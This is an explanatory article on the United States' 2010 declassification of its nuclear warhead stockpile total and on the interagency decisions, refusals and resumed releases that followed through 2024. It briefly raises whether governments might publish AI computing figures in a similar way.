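# The US Release of Its Total Nuclear Stockpile Number, and Whether AI Figures Could Be Published the Same Way

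## What does the US nuclear stockpile total count, and why was it secret?

On 3 May 2010 the United States government announced that its nuclear stockpile had held 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. Its fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), also lists a total for every year back to 1962. No treaty required the release. Earlier administrations had kept the current total secret through the Cold War and for almost twenty years after it. The Department of Energy's updated fact sheet, *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, gives the most recent official figure, 3,748 warheads in September 2023.

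Unilateral transparency means choosing to publish information about one's own forces, with no treaty obligation and no promise that others will reciprocate. The US nuclear stockpile total is one of the longest-running examples. Governments could in principle publish similar figures for artificial intelligence, such as how much computing capacity they control, and the nuclear record gives some idea of how that might go. Because "stockpile" has a narrower meaning than it seems to, interpreting that record requires knowing what the number counts.

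### What is in the 5,113

The stockpile consists of the active and inactive warheads in military custody. Active warheads are ready for use or close to it, and have installed tritium bottles and other parts that need regular replacement. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion, and crews have to keep replacing it because it decays. Active warheads include those on missiles, those the military must be able to deploy at short notice, and logistics spares. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (2010), held on the day of the release, an anonymous defence official said that bombers no longer stand on runway alert, so most of their weapons are in storage from day to day, but a number of those stored weapons still count as active.

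Inactive warheads are stored at a depot with their tritium bottles removed. Technicians still inspect them, sometimes by cutting a component open, and the government keeps some of them as a hedge against technical problems in other warheads in the stockpile.

The stockpile total excludes retired warheads, although they may still be in one piece. These warheads are waiting to be dismantled, and nobody replaces their ageing parts. The energy official at the briefing compared the stockpile to a car kept ready for a trip, with a good battery and sound tyres; the government does no such maintenance on retired warheads beyond keeping them safe. Putting one back into service would take a great deal of work. A dismantled warhead has been taken apart into its components.

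The 5,113 total covers every active and inactive warhead, deployed or stored, but excludes what the officials called "several thousand" retired ones. Reporters pressed for the number of retired warheads, and one cited an outside estimate of 8,000 to a little over 9,000 warheads in all. The energy official disputed that estimate but could not give the right figure because the government had not declassified it. His defence colleague said anyone could add several thousand to 5,113 and get a pretty good idea. The later fact sheet gives the number of retired warheads in 2023 as about 2,000. Added to the stockpile of 3,748, that makes roughly 5,750 intact warheads.

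The stockpile total falls when warheads are retired, even if they are still intact. A Department of Energy fact sheet from the 1990s, *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, describes retirement as "an accounting change" that authorises a weapon's removal from the stockpile and its transfer to the department. In fiscal year 2007, which ended on 30 September 2007, the stockpile fell by 2,144 warheads, from 7,853 to 5,709. That was almost four times the 545 warheads the department dismantled that year. The stockpile can also grow while warheads are being dismantled, as in fiscal year 2022, when it rose by 55 and the department dismantled 122.

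The total also includes both strategic and non-strategic weapons. Strategic weapons are those for intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. All others are non-strategic, or "tactical". The defence official gave as examples the weapons deployed in Europe and the nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which the United States was then retiring. The government said only that the number of non-strategic weapons fell by about 90 percent between 1991 and 2009. It gave no starting number, so readers cannot calculate how many were left.

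The officials released 5,113 only as an aggregate figure. They would not divide it into active and inactive warheads, name the types it included, or say how many were in Europe. When a reporter asked how many the United States could fire at a given time, the defence official cited the 2002 Moscow Treaty, under which the country had agreed to hold its deployed strategic weapons between 1,700 and 2,200, but warned that even this was not the number it could launch immediately.

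### Why the number is secret by default

A presidential executive order governs most American military secrets, and officials can set a date or event that ends the secrecy. Nuclear secrets fall under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the government can release the stockpile total only after several legal steps.

All data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons belongs to a category called Restricted Data. Officials presume that new information of this kind is secret until the Energy Department decides otherwise.

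Section 142 of the Act allows the Energy and Defense departments to move some information out of the Restricted Data category. They must agree that it relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons and that the safeguards for ordinary defence secrets can protect it. The information, which includes the stockpile total, is then called Formerly Restricted Data (FRD). Despite the name, it is still secret, and foreign governments can receive it only under a formal cooperation agreement.

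Release also requires both departments to agree that publication would not create "an unreasonable risk to the common defense and security". If they disagree, the President decides.

*Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Energy Department regulation usually known as Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the criteria officials apply. They consider whether a fact is already so widely known that guarding it would make the classification system less credible. They also consider whether releasing it would help an adversary build countermeasures, or help another state or a terrorist group develop a nuclear weapon. Other criteria are the effect on foreign relations and the value of the information to public debate. Officials may not keep something secret to hide inefficiency or spare an agency embarrassment. The criteria are broad enough that two departments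 can apply them honestly to the same number and disagree.

The regulation's default is to keep the size of the weapons stockpile secret. Part 1045 presumes that the Energy Department's total inventories of weapons-usable nuclear material are unclassified only if they do not reveal that size. This exception was still in the text in July 2026, sixteen years after the first release.

FRD is also never declassified automatically with time. A document that contains it either omits the usual "declassify on" line or marks it as not applicable. Each September's total is new information, so the departments have to decide every year whether to release it, and publishing one total creates no right to the next. The Department of Energy's *Declassification Determination* for 30 September 2015 fits on one page. It covers the size of the stockpile and the number of weapons dismantled, and has signature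 lines for one official from each department. The Federation of American Scientists' *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions*, a list of such documents, has a separate entry for each year's total from 2013 to 2017.

Under Part 1045, any member of the public may ask the Energy Department to declassify information by sending a written proposal that describes it. The proposal may also give a reason for releasing the information. If the information is FRD, the department must coordinate with the Defense Department. The procedure sets no deadline for an answer, whereas people with official access who challenge a classification are due a first response within 60 days. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation that estimates the size of nuclear arsenals, has repeatedly used this procedure to request the stockpile total. After one such request, the director of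 the Energy Department's classification office reported that he had formally passed it to the Defense Department for consideration, and his office can do little more alone.

The right to petition is less secure than the two-department rule. Congress wrote the joint decision into section 142, but the petition procedure exists only in a regulation, Part 1045, which the Energy Department moved in May 2026 to make temporary. Under its *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), Part 1045 would lapse five years after 13 July 2026 unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The department said it would withdraw the measure if significant objections arrived by 29 June. If Part 1045 lapsed, the total would still be secret under the Act, and outsiders would lose their standard way of asking for it.

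### What the public knew before 2010

The Energy and Defense Departments had argued over the number for most of the 1990s. The Energy Department's *Proposed Declassification of the Number of Nuclear Warheads in the U.S. Stockpile* (2000), a chronology drawn up late that year, reports that Energy first proposed releasing stockpile numbers in 1992 and Defense refused. General Colin Powell, then the country's senior military officer, gave out "notional" numbers the same year without Energy's clearance. That October, Congress added a clause to section 142 that let the President publish stockpile data if the former Soviet states agreed to publish theirs. Congress removed the clause two years later.

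A partial release followed under Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, who campaigned for openness about the nuclear complex. Two official documents date it differently, the 2010 fact sheet to December 1993 and the chronology to 1994. The later date fits better because the release contains dismantlement figures "as of April" 1994. A Federation of American Scientists bulletin from the time also places the release at O'Leary's second openness press conference, which came after the one in December 1993.

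The 1994 data included the total number of warheads for each year from 1945 to 1961, a period in which the total rose from 2 to 22,229. They also included the combined explosive yield of the stockpile for every year up to 1994, retirements up to 1989, and dismantlements from 1980 to early 1994. The warhead totals stopped at 1961 because some weapon types that had entered service in 1962 or later were still in the stockpile, and the departments would not release any total that included a type still in use.

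That line protected recent totals much better than old ones. Alongside the totals, the Energy Department published how many warheads the country had built each year, counting only types that had since left service completely. Up to 1961, each total exactly equals the previous year's total plus builds minus retirements. Continuing the same calculation past 1961 gives the following.

| Year | Sum from the 1994 data | Official total, published 2010 |
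|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 25,992 | 25,540 |
| 1967 | 31,005 | 31,255 |
| 1980 | 19,194 | 24,104 |
| 1989 | 8,664 | 22,217 |

A reader could have calculated the 1967 peak, the largest stockpile the United States ever had, by hand to within 1 percent. By 1989 the same method misses more than half the warheads, presumably because the data omit the number of warheads built for every type still in service.

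The departments had agreed in 1994 that they could release further totals one year after the relevant weapons retired. When Energy proposed in 1998 to extend the series by three years, to 1964, Defense refused again. The chronology records no appeal to the President on either refusal. In May 2000 Eugene Habiger, a retired Air Force general who ran security at the Energy Department, went much further. He proposed to his Pentagon counterpart that they declassify all totals, "past, present, and future", and break them down by purpose, delivery system and active or inactive status. This would have ended the need for yearly decisions and made more detail public than the 2010 release did, but it was not adopted. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2004), the part of the Energy Department that looks after warheads, announced a "significant reduction" in the total stockpile by 2012, but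 the report containing the plan was still secret.

FAS had already published its own estimate in February 2009. According to Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, it was only 87 warheads away from the official 5,113, an error of less than 2 percent. But nobody outside the government, including FAS, could have known how accurate the estimate was until the official number came out.

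### Voluntary totals and treaty declarations

The United States published some warhead numbers under New START, the US-Russian treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The treaty required both countries to exchange their totals of these warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases, and Article VII provided for the totals' public release. The stockpile total comes with no such obligation or inspections, but it covers far more, including the stored warheads, spares and tactical weapons that New START left out. The stockpile total of 5,113 was therefore never going to fall to 1,550 when the treaty took effect. The treaty numbers were also easier to declassify. Papers that open with the Department of Energy's *Declassification* (2005) show that the departments cleared the total of deployed strategic warheads within six months of Energy raising the matter,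 because the Pentagon wanted to give Russia an updated figure at a meeting that May. In 2011 they gave standing permission to release any such total, but no sub-totals, so New START figures did not need a new decision each time. New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the duty to exchange numbers.

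## Why did the United States publish the number in 2010?

The Pentagon published the total itself in 2010, after turning down three Energy Department proposals to do so between 1992 and 2000. By then, a commission led by two former defence secretaries had criticised the secrecy, and the president, who had made nuclear disarmament a goal, wanted to show other governments evidence of progress.

### The Pentagon's last refusal

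The last of the three was General Habiger's broad proposal of May 2000. Inside Defense's trade-press report *DOD DOE nuclear stockpile info must remain secret* describes the Pentagon's reply, a letter dated 20 December, evidently of the same year. Arthur Money, the Pentagon's chief information officer, refused because the information "is directly relevant to the reconstitution of nuclear forces". Reconstitution means putting stored warheads back on missiles and bombers. An adversary who knew the number and condition of US spare warheads could judge how large a force the United States could rebuild and how fast.

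This argument is stronger for keeping the status of the warheads secret than for keeping their total number secret. Much of what Money wanted to protect stayed secret, because the figure published in 2010 does not show how many stored warheads could return to service quickly.

The Energy Department could not easily get around a Pentagon refusal. According to a volume from the National Academies Press, such disputes went in the 1990s to the Nuclear Weapons Council, whose members included senior officials of both departments. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) reported in its secrecy newsletter that the Pentagon had also blocked the release of retired weapons' explosive yields, and that the Pentagon and the State Department had together blocked a list of former storage sites abroad. "We get blamed for a lot of stuff that's not our fault," an Energy official told the newsletter.

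### The Perry-Schlesinger commission

In 2008 Congress set up a twelve-person commission to review American nuclear policy, and its final report came out on 6 May 2009. Each party's leaders on the armed services committees chose six members. William Perry was chairman and James Schlesinger was vice-chairman. Both were former Secretaries of Defense, and Schlesinger had also been the first Secretary of Energy (United States Institute of Peace, *Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States*, 2009). He had therefore run both departments that had to agree to any release.

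*America's Strategic Posture*, the 2009 report of the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, found "an unneeded degree of secrecy" about the number of American nuclear weapons, including inactive and retired warheads as well as deployed ones. The commission made a cautious recommendation that the government review its secrecy policies with a view to "appropriate public disclosure", and let the government decide what was appropriate. The report's own appendix could give only a rounded estimate of the American arsenal, 9,400 warheads including retired ones, and noted that more precise numbers were generally classified.

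The recommendation carried weight mainly because commissioners who disagreed about other nuclear policies agreed about secrecy. They were divided over the treaty banning nuclear tests, and some doubted that abolishing nuclear weapons was desirable.

In its chapter on non-proliferation, the commission wanted the United States first to secure an agreement with Russia under which both countries would regularly report their nuclear inventories, and then to invite the other nuclear powers to do the same. It also wanted Washington to resume publishing the number of warheads it dismantled each year, which could help American diplomats show progress under Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which the parties undertake to pursue disarmament. The Obama administration published its total without first reaching a reporting agreement with Russia.

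### An assessment that ran late

The administration considered the question in its Nuclear Posture Review, a study of nuclear policy that it published in April 2010. The defence official at the Department of Defense briefing said the reviewers had looked from the start for ways to increase transparency, and credited the commission with recommending the declassification. But the review was already overdue and they were still assessing the consequences, so the administration published it without a stockpile total and the work continued for a few more weeks.

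The remaining worry was about proliferation. *Obama administration discloses size of U.S. nuclear arsenal* (2010), a newspaper report republished by the Islamabad think tank SASSI, describes months of debate in which some intelligence officials feared that the numbers would give would-be bomb-makers a clue to how much plutonium a weapon needs. The obvious method is to divide a rough figure for the total plutonium in the warheads by the number of warheads, which gives an average.

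Accounts differ on how serious the opposition was. A reporter at the briefing asked whether the administration had needed to overcome resistance from the intelligence agencies. The defence official said no, adding that he had seen the stories. He said officials had asked the agencies a broad question, received interim results and then asked a narrower one. He said the process ended with very high confidence that the release posed no proliferation risk.

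Clinton, then Secretary of State, answered a similar question the same afternoon in *Press Availability at the United Nations* (2010). She did not deny that colleagues had objected, and said the matter had ended in general agreement, "as with many vigorous debates". *U.S. to Reveal Size of Nuclear Stockpile* is a digest of advance press coverage by the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that finances arms-control work. It says officials at the Energy and State departments argued for release, against unnamed opponents elsewhere in the administration. The accounts are compatible if the intelligence officials' worry was genuine and the later, narrower questions settled it.

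The United States released the number on the day the five-yearly NPT Review Conference opened in New York. The defence official called this timing "fortuitous" and attributed it to the late assessment. That may explain why the number was not ready in April, but the administration clearly made use of the date. According to Ploughshares Fund's *NPT Review Conference Day One* (2010), senior officials told the *New York Times* the day before the release that it would help show the country was honouring its treaty commitments.

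### What the government released on 3 May

The Christian Science Monitor's *In a first, US will disclose how many nuclear weapons it has* noted that the last Review Conference, in 2005, was widely judged a failure. At the start of the 2010 conference, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said that the United States had never respected its non-proliferation commitments, and the American, British and French delegations walked out during his speech.

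Later that day, Clinton (2010) told the delegates in *Statement by Secretary of State Hillary Rodham Clinton* that "beginning today" the United States would make public the size of its stockpile and the number of weapons it had dismantled since 1991. She did not give the figures. The Pentagon issued them shortly afterwards in its fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*.

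| Data | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Total for each year from 1962 to 2009 | Active and inactive shares, warhead types, number in Europe |
| Dismantlement | Total for each fiscal year from 1994 to 2009, 8,748 in all | Exact number of retired warheads still waiting |
| Non-strategic weapons | A cut of about 90 percent between September 1991 and September 2009 | The number at either date |

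The stockpile shrank from its peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 22,217 in September 1989, just before the Berlin Wall fell. The decline after the Cold War was uneven. The stockpile fell by more than 11,000 warheads between 1989 and 1994, by only 522 over the next eight years, and by another 4,748 between 2002 and 2007. It fell by 160 in the fiscal year when Obama took office. Earlier presidents had therefore made most of the cuts that his administration was presenting in New York, without publishing the totals.

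The dismantlement figures are less favorable to the United States. Technicians took apart 1,393 warheads in 1995 but only 144 in 2001, and no more than 350 in any year from 1999 to 2006. Between 2002 and 2007, the stockpile fell by 4,748 warheads but technicians dismantled only 1,506, so the backlog of retired warheads must have grown by at least 3,200. The energy official at the briefing said that the department aimed to clear the backlog by about 2022, and that progress varied from year to year because some of the older, larger weapons needed special procedures.

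Clinton gave 1991 as the starting date, but the fact sheet's dismantlement figures begin in 1994. The government had already released the figures for earlier years, and the defence official pointed out that the two sets together form a continuous record.

### What the officials would not say

The officials turned down requests for more detail throughout the briefing. The defence official would not give an American estimate of the Russian arsenal or say how far the New START treaty would reduce the stockpile. He said the administration would give the Senate its estimates of the reduction when it sought approval for the treaty.

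The energy official said his department was still considering whether to release the exact number of retired warheads. More analysis had to come first, although "on the surface" he saw no harm to national security.

The government guarded information about its weapons in Europe much more closely. The National Security Archive's *7,000 Warheads in NATO's Forces* (2015) found that, five years after the release, the presence of American nuclear weapons in Italy, Turkey, Belgium and the Netherlands was still an official secret. The Archive, a research group that seeks the release of government documents, had repeatedly asked for major studies of the overseas stockpile. A figure for Europe would have raised the question of which allies hosted the weapons, while a worldwide total doesn't identify any host. That probably helps explain why State Department officials could support publishing the total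 even though their department had blocked the release of the list of former storage sites abroad.

### How publication was meant to help

The government said it released the number to support non-proliferation and to prepare for arms-control talks that would cover every warhead. The defence official added that, as a matter of principle, the government should declassify information unless there is a compelling security reason to keep it secret.

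The non-proliferation aim rested on the bargain in the NPT. Most members have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers have promised to work towards giving theirs up. Many of the states without weapons thought the nuclear powers were not keeping their side. This mattered in 2010 because Washington was asking those states to accept tougher rules, including automatic penalties for violations and more authority for international inspectors. Evidence that the American stockpile had shrunk by three quarters since 1989 was meant to make them more willing to agree. Clinton ended her list of the administration's disarmament steps with the new figures, and said the list was for "those who doubt that the United States will do its part".

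This argument was aimed mainly at countries other than Iran. The Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States had already concluded that unilateral American cuts would have no positive effect on countries like Iran and North Korea, but it thought other states might withhold their support for non-proliferation if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps. According to The Washington Times (2010), American officials expected Iran to block a consensus and hoped for something close to a "supermajority" behind their core principles. Publishing the number could help them win that support even if it did not sway Iran.

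The second aim was to prepare for a treaty after New START, which Obama and the Russian president had signed in April. The administration wanted the next treaty to cover what the defence official called the stockpile, including stored and tactical warheads. Earlier treaties offered little to build on because they had dealt mainly with missiles, submarines and bombers. The first START treaty had assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile instead of counting them. Washington and Moscow had exchanged a great deal of data about launchers but much less about warheads. The defence official said that the Russians had not received the new figures in advance.

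A limit on all warheads would require each side to declare how many it had. By publishing first, the United States gave its own starting figure and was better placed to ask for Russia's. The defence official spoke of a "model" for others to follow. He named China in particular, because Washington had "quite little visibility" into the Chinese nuclear programme.

The release was less useful for non-strategic weapons, which worried American negotiators most. The commission had estimated that Russia had 3,800 operational non-strategic warheads and the United States had fewer than 500. Washington wanted Moscow to discuss that imbalance, but disclosed only the percentage by which it had cut its own non-strategic weapons. Kristensen welcomed the release as "a monumental step" and asked the government to publish separate strategic and non-strategic totals next.

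If Russia valued the American total, the United States also gave up a chance to trade it for the Russian one by publishing first. The commission's proposal for a joint agreement would have allowed such a trade. The administration was betting that setting an example would persuade Russia more effectively than offering a trade, or at least sooner.

### Reactions in May 2010

Arms-control groups welcomed the release. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told The Washington Times it was "a huge positive step forward". The only regret expressed in the Federation of American Scientists' secrecy newsletter was that it had taken so long. Kristensen expected the release to put significant pressure on other nuclear powers, because those that stayed silent would now look secretive.

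An editorial in The Washington Times (2010) on 5 May accused Obama of "deliberately exposing a chink in America's defensive armor" by publishing the number. It argued that precise information about the arsenal could only help America's adversaries, and doubted that other nuclear powers would do the same. It also called the release a concession to Ahmadinejad, who in its view had goaded Washington into disarming while his own programme advanced. Hudson Institute's *Assessing the NPT Debates So Far* objected that Clinton, by starting her speech around the announcement with cuts to the American arsenal, had implied that the NPT was above all a disarmament treaty.

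Two other sceptics doubted that the number would make the impression the administration wanted. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in Reuters' *US says nuclear arsenal includes 5,113 warheads* (2010), predicted that the states most concerned about disarmament would look at how many warheads remained rather than how many were gone. Danielle Pletka of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expected hostile governments to do the same. In a press report reposted online under the heading *The 2010 TIME 100*, she said they would treat the figure as a new grievance and refuse to disarm until the United States came down to their level. Both had a point, because the government could not control whether listeners focused on the 84 percent cut since 1967 or the 5,113 warheads left.

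Clinton's main answer to the security critics was that most experts already knew the figure. Outsiders had been estimating it for decades. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Private sleuths pierced nuclear veil* reports that when Tom Cochran and Bill Arkin published an estimate in 1984, alarmed officials called them in to ask where the numbers had come from.

If experts already knew the number, it is not obvious what other governments gained from its release. Kimball argued that accurate private estimates are no substitute for a government making clear how many weapons it has and how far it has cut them. Other states can hold a government to an official total by quoting it back and comparing it with the next one, whereas Washington could always decline to comment on an outside estimate. On this view, the May 2010 release mainly made the United States more accountable and added only slightly to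 what other governments knew.

The Review Conference ended on 28 May with a final report that all 189 members approved, including Iran. Physics Today's *Obama's nuclear weapons agenda is on multiple rapid tracks* (2010) called the results modest and arguably more symbolic than substantive, but thought it remarkable that members reached consensus at all. Nobody can say how much the stockpile figure contributed, because Clinton had also arrived with a new treaty with Russia and a narrower policy on using nuclear weapons. In the speech announcing the figure's release, she had also promised $50 million for peaceful nuclear projects, backed the goal of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and said the administration would ask the Senate to ratify the protocols to two nuclear-weapon-free zones.

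## Why have releases stopped and resumed since 2010?

Each new total needs approval from both the Energy and Defense departments, so publication stops whenever either declines, and neither has to announce this. The Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations each published some totals and withheld others. The government has given public reasons for its releases, but when it refused, it told requesters only that the number was secret or that it could not declassify it "at this time".

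The totals in this table all come from the Department of Energy's fact sheet of July 2024.

| 30 September | Official total | Date published or refused | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5,066 | Published 29 April 2014 | Obama |
| 2011 | 4,897 | Published 29 April 2014 | Obama |
| 2012 | 4,881 | Published 29 April 2014 | Obama |
| 2013 | 4,804 | Published 29 April 2014 | Obama |
| 2014 | 4,717 | Published between 2015 and January 2017 | Obama |
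| 2015 | 4,571 | Published between 2015 and January 2017 | Obama |
| 2016 | 4,018 | Published between 2015 and January 2017 | Obama |
| 2017 | 3,822 | Published March 2018 | Trump |
| 2018 | 3,785 | Refused by April 2019; published 5 October 2021 | Trump, then Biden |
| 2019 | 3,805 | Withheld; published 5 October 2021 | Trump, then Biden |
| 2020 | 3,750 | Refused in late 2020 or January 2021; published 5 October 2021 | Trump, then Biden |
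| 2021 | 3,713 | Refused spring 2023; published July 2024 | Biden |
| 2022 | 3,768 | Refused 6 June 2023; published July 2024 | Biden |
| 2023 | 3,748 | Refused February 2024; published July 2024 | Biden |
| 2024 and 2025 | None | No known release by early October 2026 | Biden, then Trump |

The US government eventually published every total up to 2023, so the stoppages before then only delayed the numbers. The longest delay was under Obama, when the total for September 2010 took three years and seven months to appear. Each total that Trump's first administration withheld was delayed for less time.

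### The gap before 2014

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) ran into the first stoppage when it asked the Pentagon for records of the current stockpile size under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to government records. The Pentagon refused because the number was secret under the Atomic Energy Act. FAS called it dispiriting that the size of the arsenal was "once again classified".

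FAS appealed, quoting an anonymous Pentagon official who in May 2010 had called the release a model for other countries. It also petitioned the Energy Department to start declassifying the number.

Inertia or a turn against transparency within the Obama administration could explain the refusal and the gap in releases equally well. If the departments had not yet cleared a new total when the request arrived, the records officer would have had little choice but to refuse it.

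The departments resumed releases on 29 April 2014, when a Department of Energy fact sheet put the stockpile at 4,804 warheads in September 2013 and gave figures for the three previous years. The stated reasons were much the same as in 2010.

The new figures suited a government that wanted credit for disarmament. The stockpile had fallen by 309 warheads since September 2009, and technicians had dismantled 1,204, so the backlog of retired warheads must have shrunk by roughly 900. Officials therefore had little reason to withhold the figures to avoid embarrassment.

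### One year at a time

In May 2014, FAS proposed that the government declassify the stockpile total routinely, so that nobody would have to ask each year. The proposal went to a joint working group in which the two departments decide questions about FRD. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, director of the Energy Department's classification office, replied in a letter of 30 December 2014, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Size of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Remains Classified* quotes. He wrote that the group could not agree to the request "at this time". It would consider each later total only if someone requested it separately after that fiscal year had ended.

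The departments could in principle have given the stockpile number a permanent clearance, as they had for the New START totals, although those were tied to a treaty. An administration that wanted secrecy would then have had to withdraw the clearance. Under the case-by-case rule, it can simply leave a request unanswered or refuse it in a short letter.

For a few years the rule caused little trouble. FAS asked for the 2014 total within days of getting the letter, and the Obama administration released the 2014, 2015 and 2016 totals before it left office in January 2017. The 2016 total was 4,018 warheads, 553 fewer than in 2015 and the largest one-year drop since 2007.

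The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) petitioned again in October 2017, when there was no indication of what the new president would do. The government granted the request. FAS's *2017 Nuclear Stockpile Total Declassified* reported a total of 3,822 warheads and 354 dismantled during the year, up from 258. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) dates the release to March 2018. Weston-Dawkes told FAS that its request had been "the original driver" and said he regretted how long the decision had taken, but that "in the end the process does work".

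His comment suggests that a release can happen without much White House interest. The 2018 release required an outside request and no objection from two departments, and a year later one of them objected.

### The Pentagon refuses in 2019

FAS sent its request for the 2018 total on 1 October 2018, the day after the fiscal year ended. Steven Aftergood, who directed its work on government secrecy, wrote most of these requests. Aftergood (2019) reported on 17 April, in *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile*, that the Pentagon had refused this one. The Energy Department had not objected. Weston-Dawkes relayed the Pentagon's decision, which also covered the number of warheads dismantled, in a letter that gave no reason.

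Aftergood could not reach any of the people who made the decision. The Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment, according to the Associated Press' *US halts recent practice of disclosing nuclear weapon total*.

The only explanation from inside the government came from an official whom Aftergood did not name. The official said that a main purpose of publishing had been to set an example, but Russia had not become more open in response. He added that "it's not a bilateral world anymore", so the Pentagon would want more openness from China as well. When Aftergood asked whether new American weapons programmes had made the government more secretive, the official doubted it and thought the programmes gave the government a reason to make its direction clear.

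This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one anonymous source and does not explain the timing. Russia and China had not published their totals in March 2018 either, when the same administration published its own total of 3,822 warheads. Disappointment with them may have built up until someone at the Pentagon acted on it, but no public document identifies who that was or what changed in the thirteen months after that release.

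The Washington Times (2021) gave a different motive, reporting that the Trump administration had withheld the number to protect its efforts to deter nuclear-armed adversaries. That may be right, but the refusal letter does not mention deterrence.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*, Kristensen, who leads the group's estimates of nuclear arsenals, offered what he presented as guesses about why the releases had stopped. Officials who had always disliked the policy might have seen a chance to end it. The administration's 2018 nuclear review had stressed competition with other great powers, which might have made secrecy more attractive. The administration might have opposed the practice because Obama began it. The United States might also have secretly begun to enlarge its stockpile, though Kristensen did not believe this.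 He thought the administration might have stopped simply "because it can", with nobody in the White House objecting.

Later data support him about the secret build-up, at least for the total that FAS had requested, which was 3,785 warheads, 37 fewer than the last published total. The stockpile grew by 20 over the following year, and officials in April 2019 may have known that a small increase was coming, but the total they refused to publish showed a decrease.

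Kristensen complained mainly that the refusal would damage American diplomacy. The administration had often criticised Russian and Chinese secrecy and now seemed to endorse it. The United States would also go to the next NPT Review Conference without figures to show progress on disarmament, and adversaries would be more likely to assume the worst.

In the trade press, ExchangeMonitor's *Pentagon Won't Declassify Nuke Stockpile Size, Science NGO Says* (2019) reported that the government had declassified the numbers for every year from 2010 through fiscal 2017. This was accurate, but it made the releases before the break look more regular than they were. The government had released four of those totals together in 2014, after a refusal.

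### Aftergood's last petition under Trump

Aftergood petitioned once more after fiscal year 2020 ended, and the working group refused again before Biden took office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size* quotes Aftergood's letter at length.

He argued that the reasons for the earlier releases still held and that any harm from publication was insignificant. He said that the United States, as the first country with nuclear weapons, should set an example of clarity, and that a credible official total would strengthen deterrence and build confidence among other governments. He added that Congress was debating the future of nuclear policy and needed facts.

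Aftergood also answered the complaint that nobody had reciprocated. The unnamed official in 2019 had judged the policy by whether Russia and China copied it. Aftergood wrote that publication "sends a valuable message" even if other nations "do not immediately follow our lead". He thought it was worthwhile even if they never did, because it informed Congress and gave other governments an official number. His claim about deterrence is the weakest part of the letter. Outside estimates already put the stockpile at about 3,800, and he did not explain why officially confirming roughly that number would make an adversary more cautious.

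The working group did not address any of these points in its reply and repeated that the information could not be declassified "at this time". FAS noted that the same administration was accusing China of a "secretive, nuclear crash buildup".

### Biden publishes, then stops

FAS asked the new administration for the number in March 2021. It had received no official reply by 5 October, when the State Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) published a total of 3,750 warheads, as ExchangeMonitor reported in *U.S. Warhead Stockpile at 3,750, State, NNSA Say* (2021). The agencies also released the two skipped totals, for 2018 and 2019.

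The official reason was again that transparency helps non-proliferation and disarmament, as DW's *US reveals number of nuclear bombs it possesses* (2021) reported. But part of the wording was weaker than in 2014, when the government had linked publication to "the pursuit of further reductions". In 2021 it mentioned only "efforts to address all types of nuclear weapons". By then the reductions had nearly stopped, and the stockpile was only 72 warheads smaller than in September 2017.

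The Arms Control Association said the Biden administration's release reversed "an unwise decision" and put pressure on more secretive states, according to Duster and Gaouette (2021), in *Biden administration reveals number of nuclear weapons in US stockpile*. The Federation of American Scientists also welcomed the release. In *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*, the group admitted that Russia and China would not follow soon, but argued that American diplomats had no case against other countries' secrecy while their own government hid its number.

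Patty-Jane Geller, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, disagreed. In *Why Did US Declassify Size of Its Nuclear Stockpile?*, Geller (2021) pointed out that Russia published nothing about its tactical warheads and that China shared even less. She doubted that an American example would persuade either country to limit its forces, and called the release "virtue signaling". She conceded that publishing the number "probably doesn't do much harm", but objected to the priorities it revealed at a time when she thought the government should concentrate on deterrence.

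She also argued that adversaries had no reason to show restraint, because they knew that the United States could not produce new nuclear weapons and that its arsenal could therefore only shrink. But according to the newly published data, the stockpile had risen slightly between September 2018 and September 2019, from 3,785 to 3,805. FAS suggested that the government might have added the W76-2, a new low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, or returned some retired warheads to the stockpile. The United States can therefore increase its total a little without a working production line, but by far less than the growth Geller feared in China.

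The October release showed that three years of secrecy had hidden a slowdown in dismantlement much better than the size of the arsenal. In 2016 the NNSA had promised to dismantle warheads 20 percent faster from fiscal year 2018. While the figures were secret, FAS assumed that dismantlement was continuing at about 300 warheads a year. The actual number was 354 in 2017, 243 in 2018, 284 in 2019 and 184 in 2020. By contrast, FAS's estimate of the stockpile for early 2021 was only 50 warheads too high.

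The government came closer to keeping a related promise, to dismantle every warhead retired before fiscal year 2009. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, a survey in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), quotes the Energy Department as saying that the pandemic had delayed the dismantling of a small number of these warheads past the 2022 deadline.

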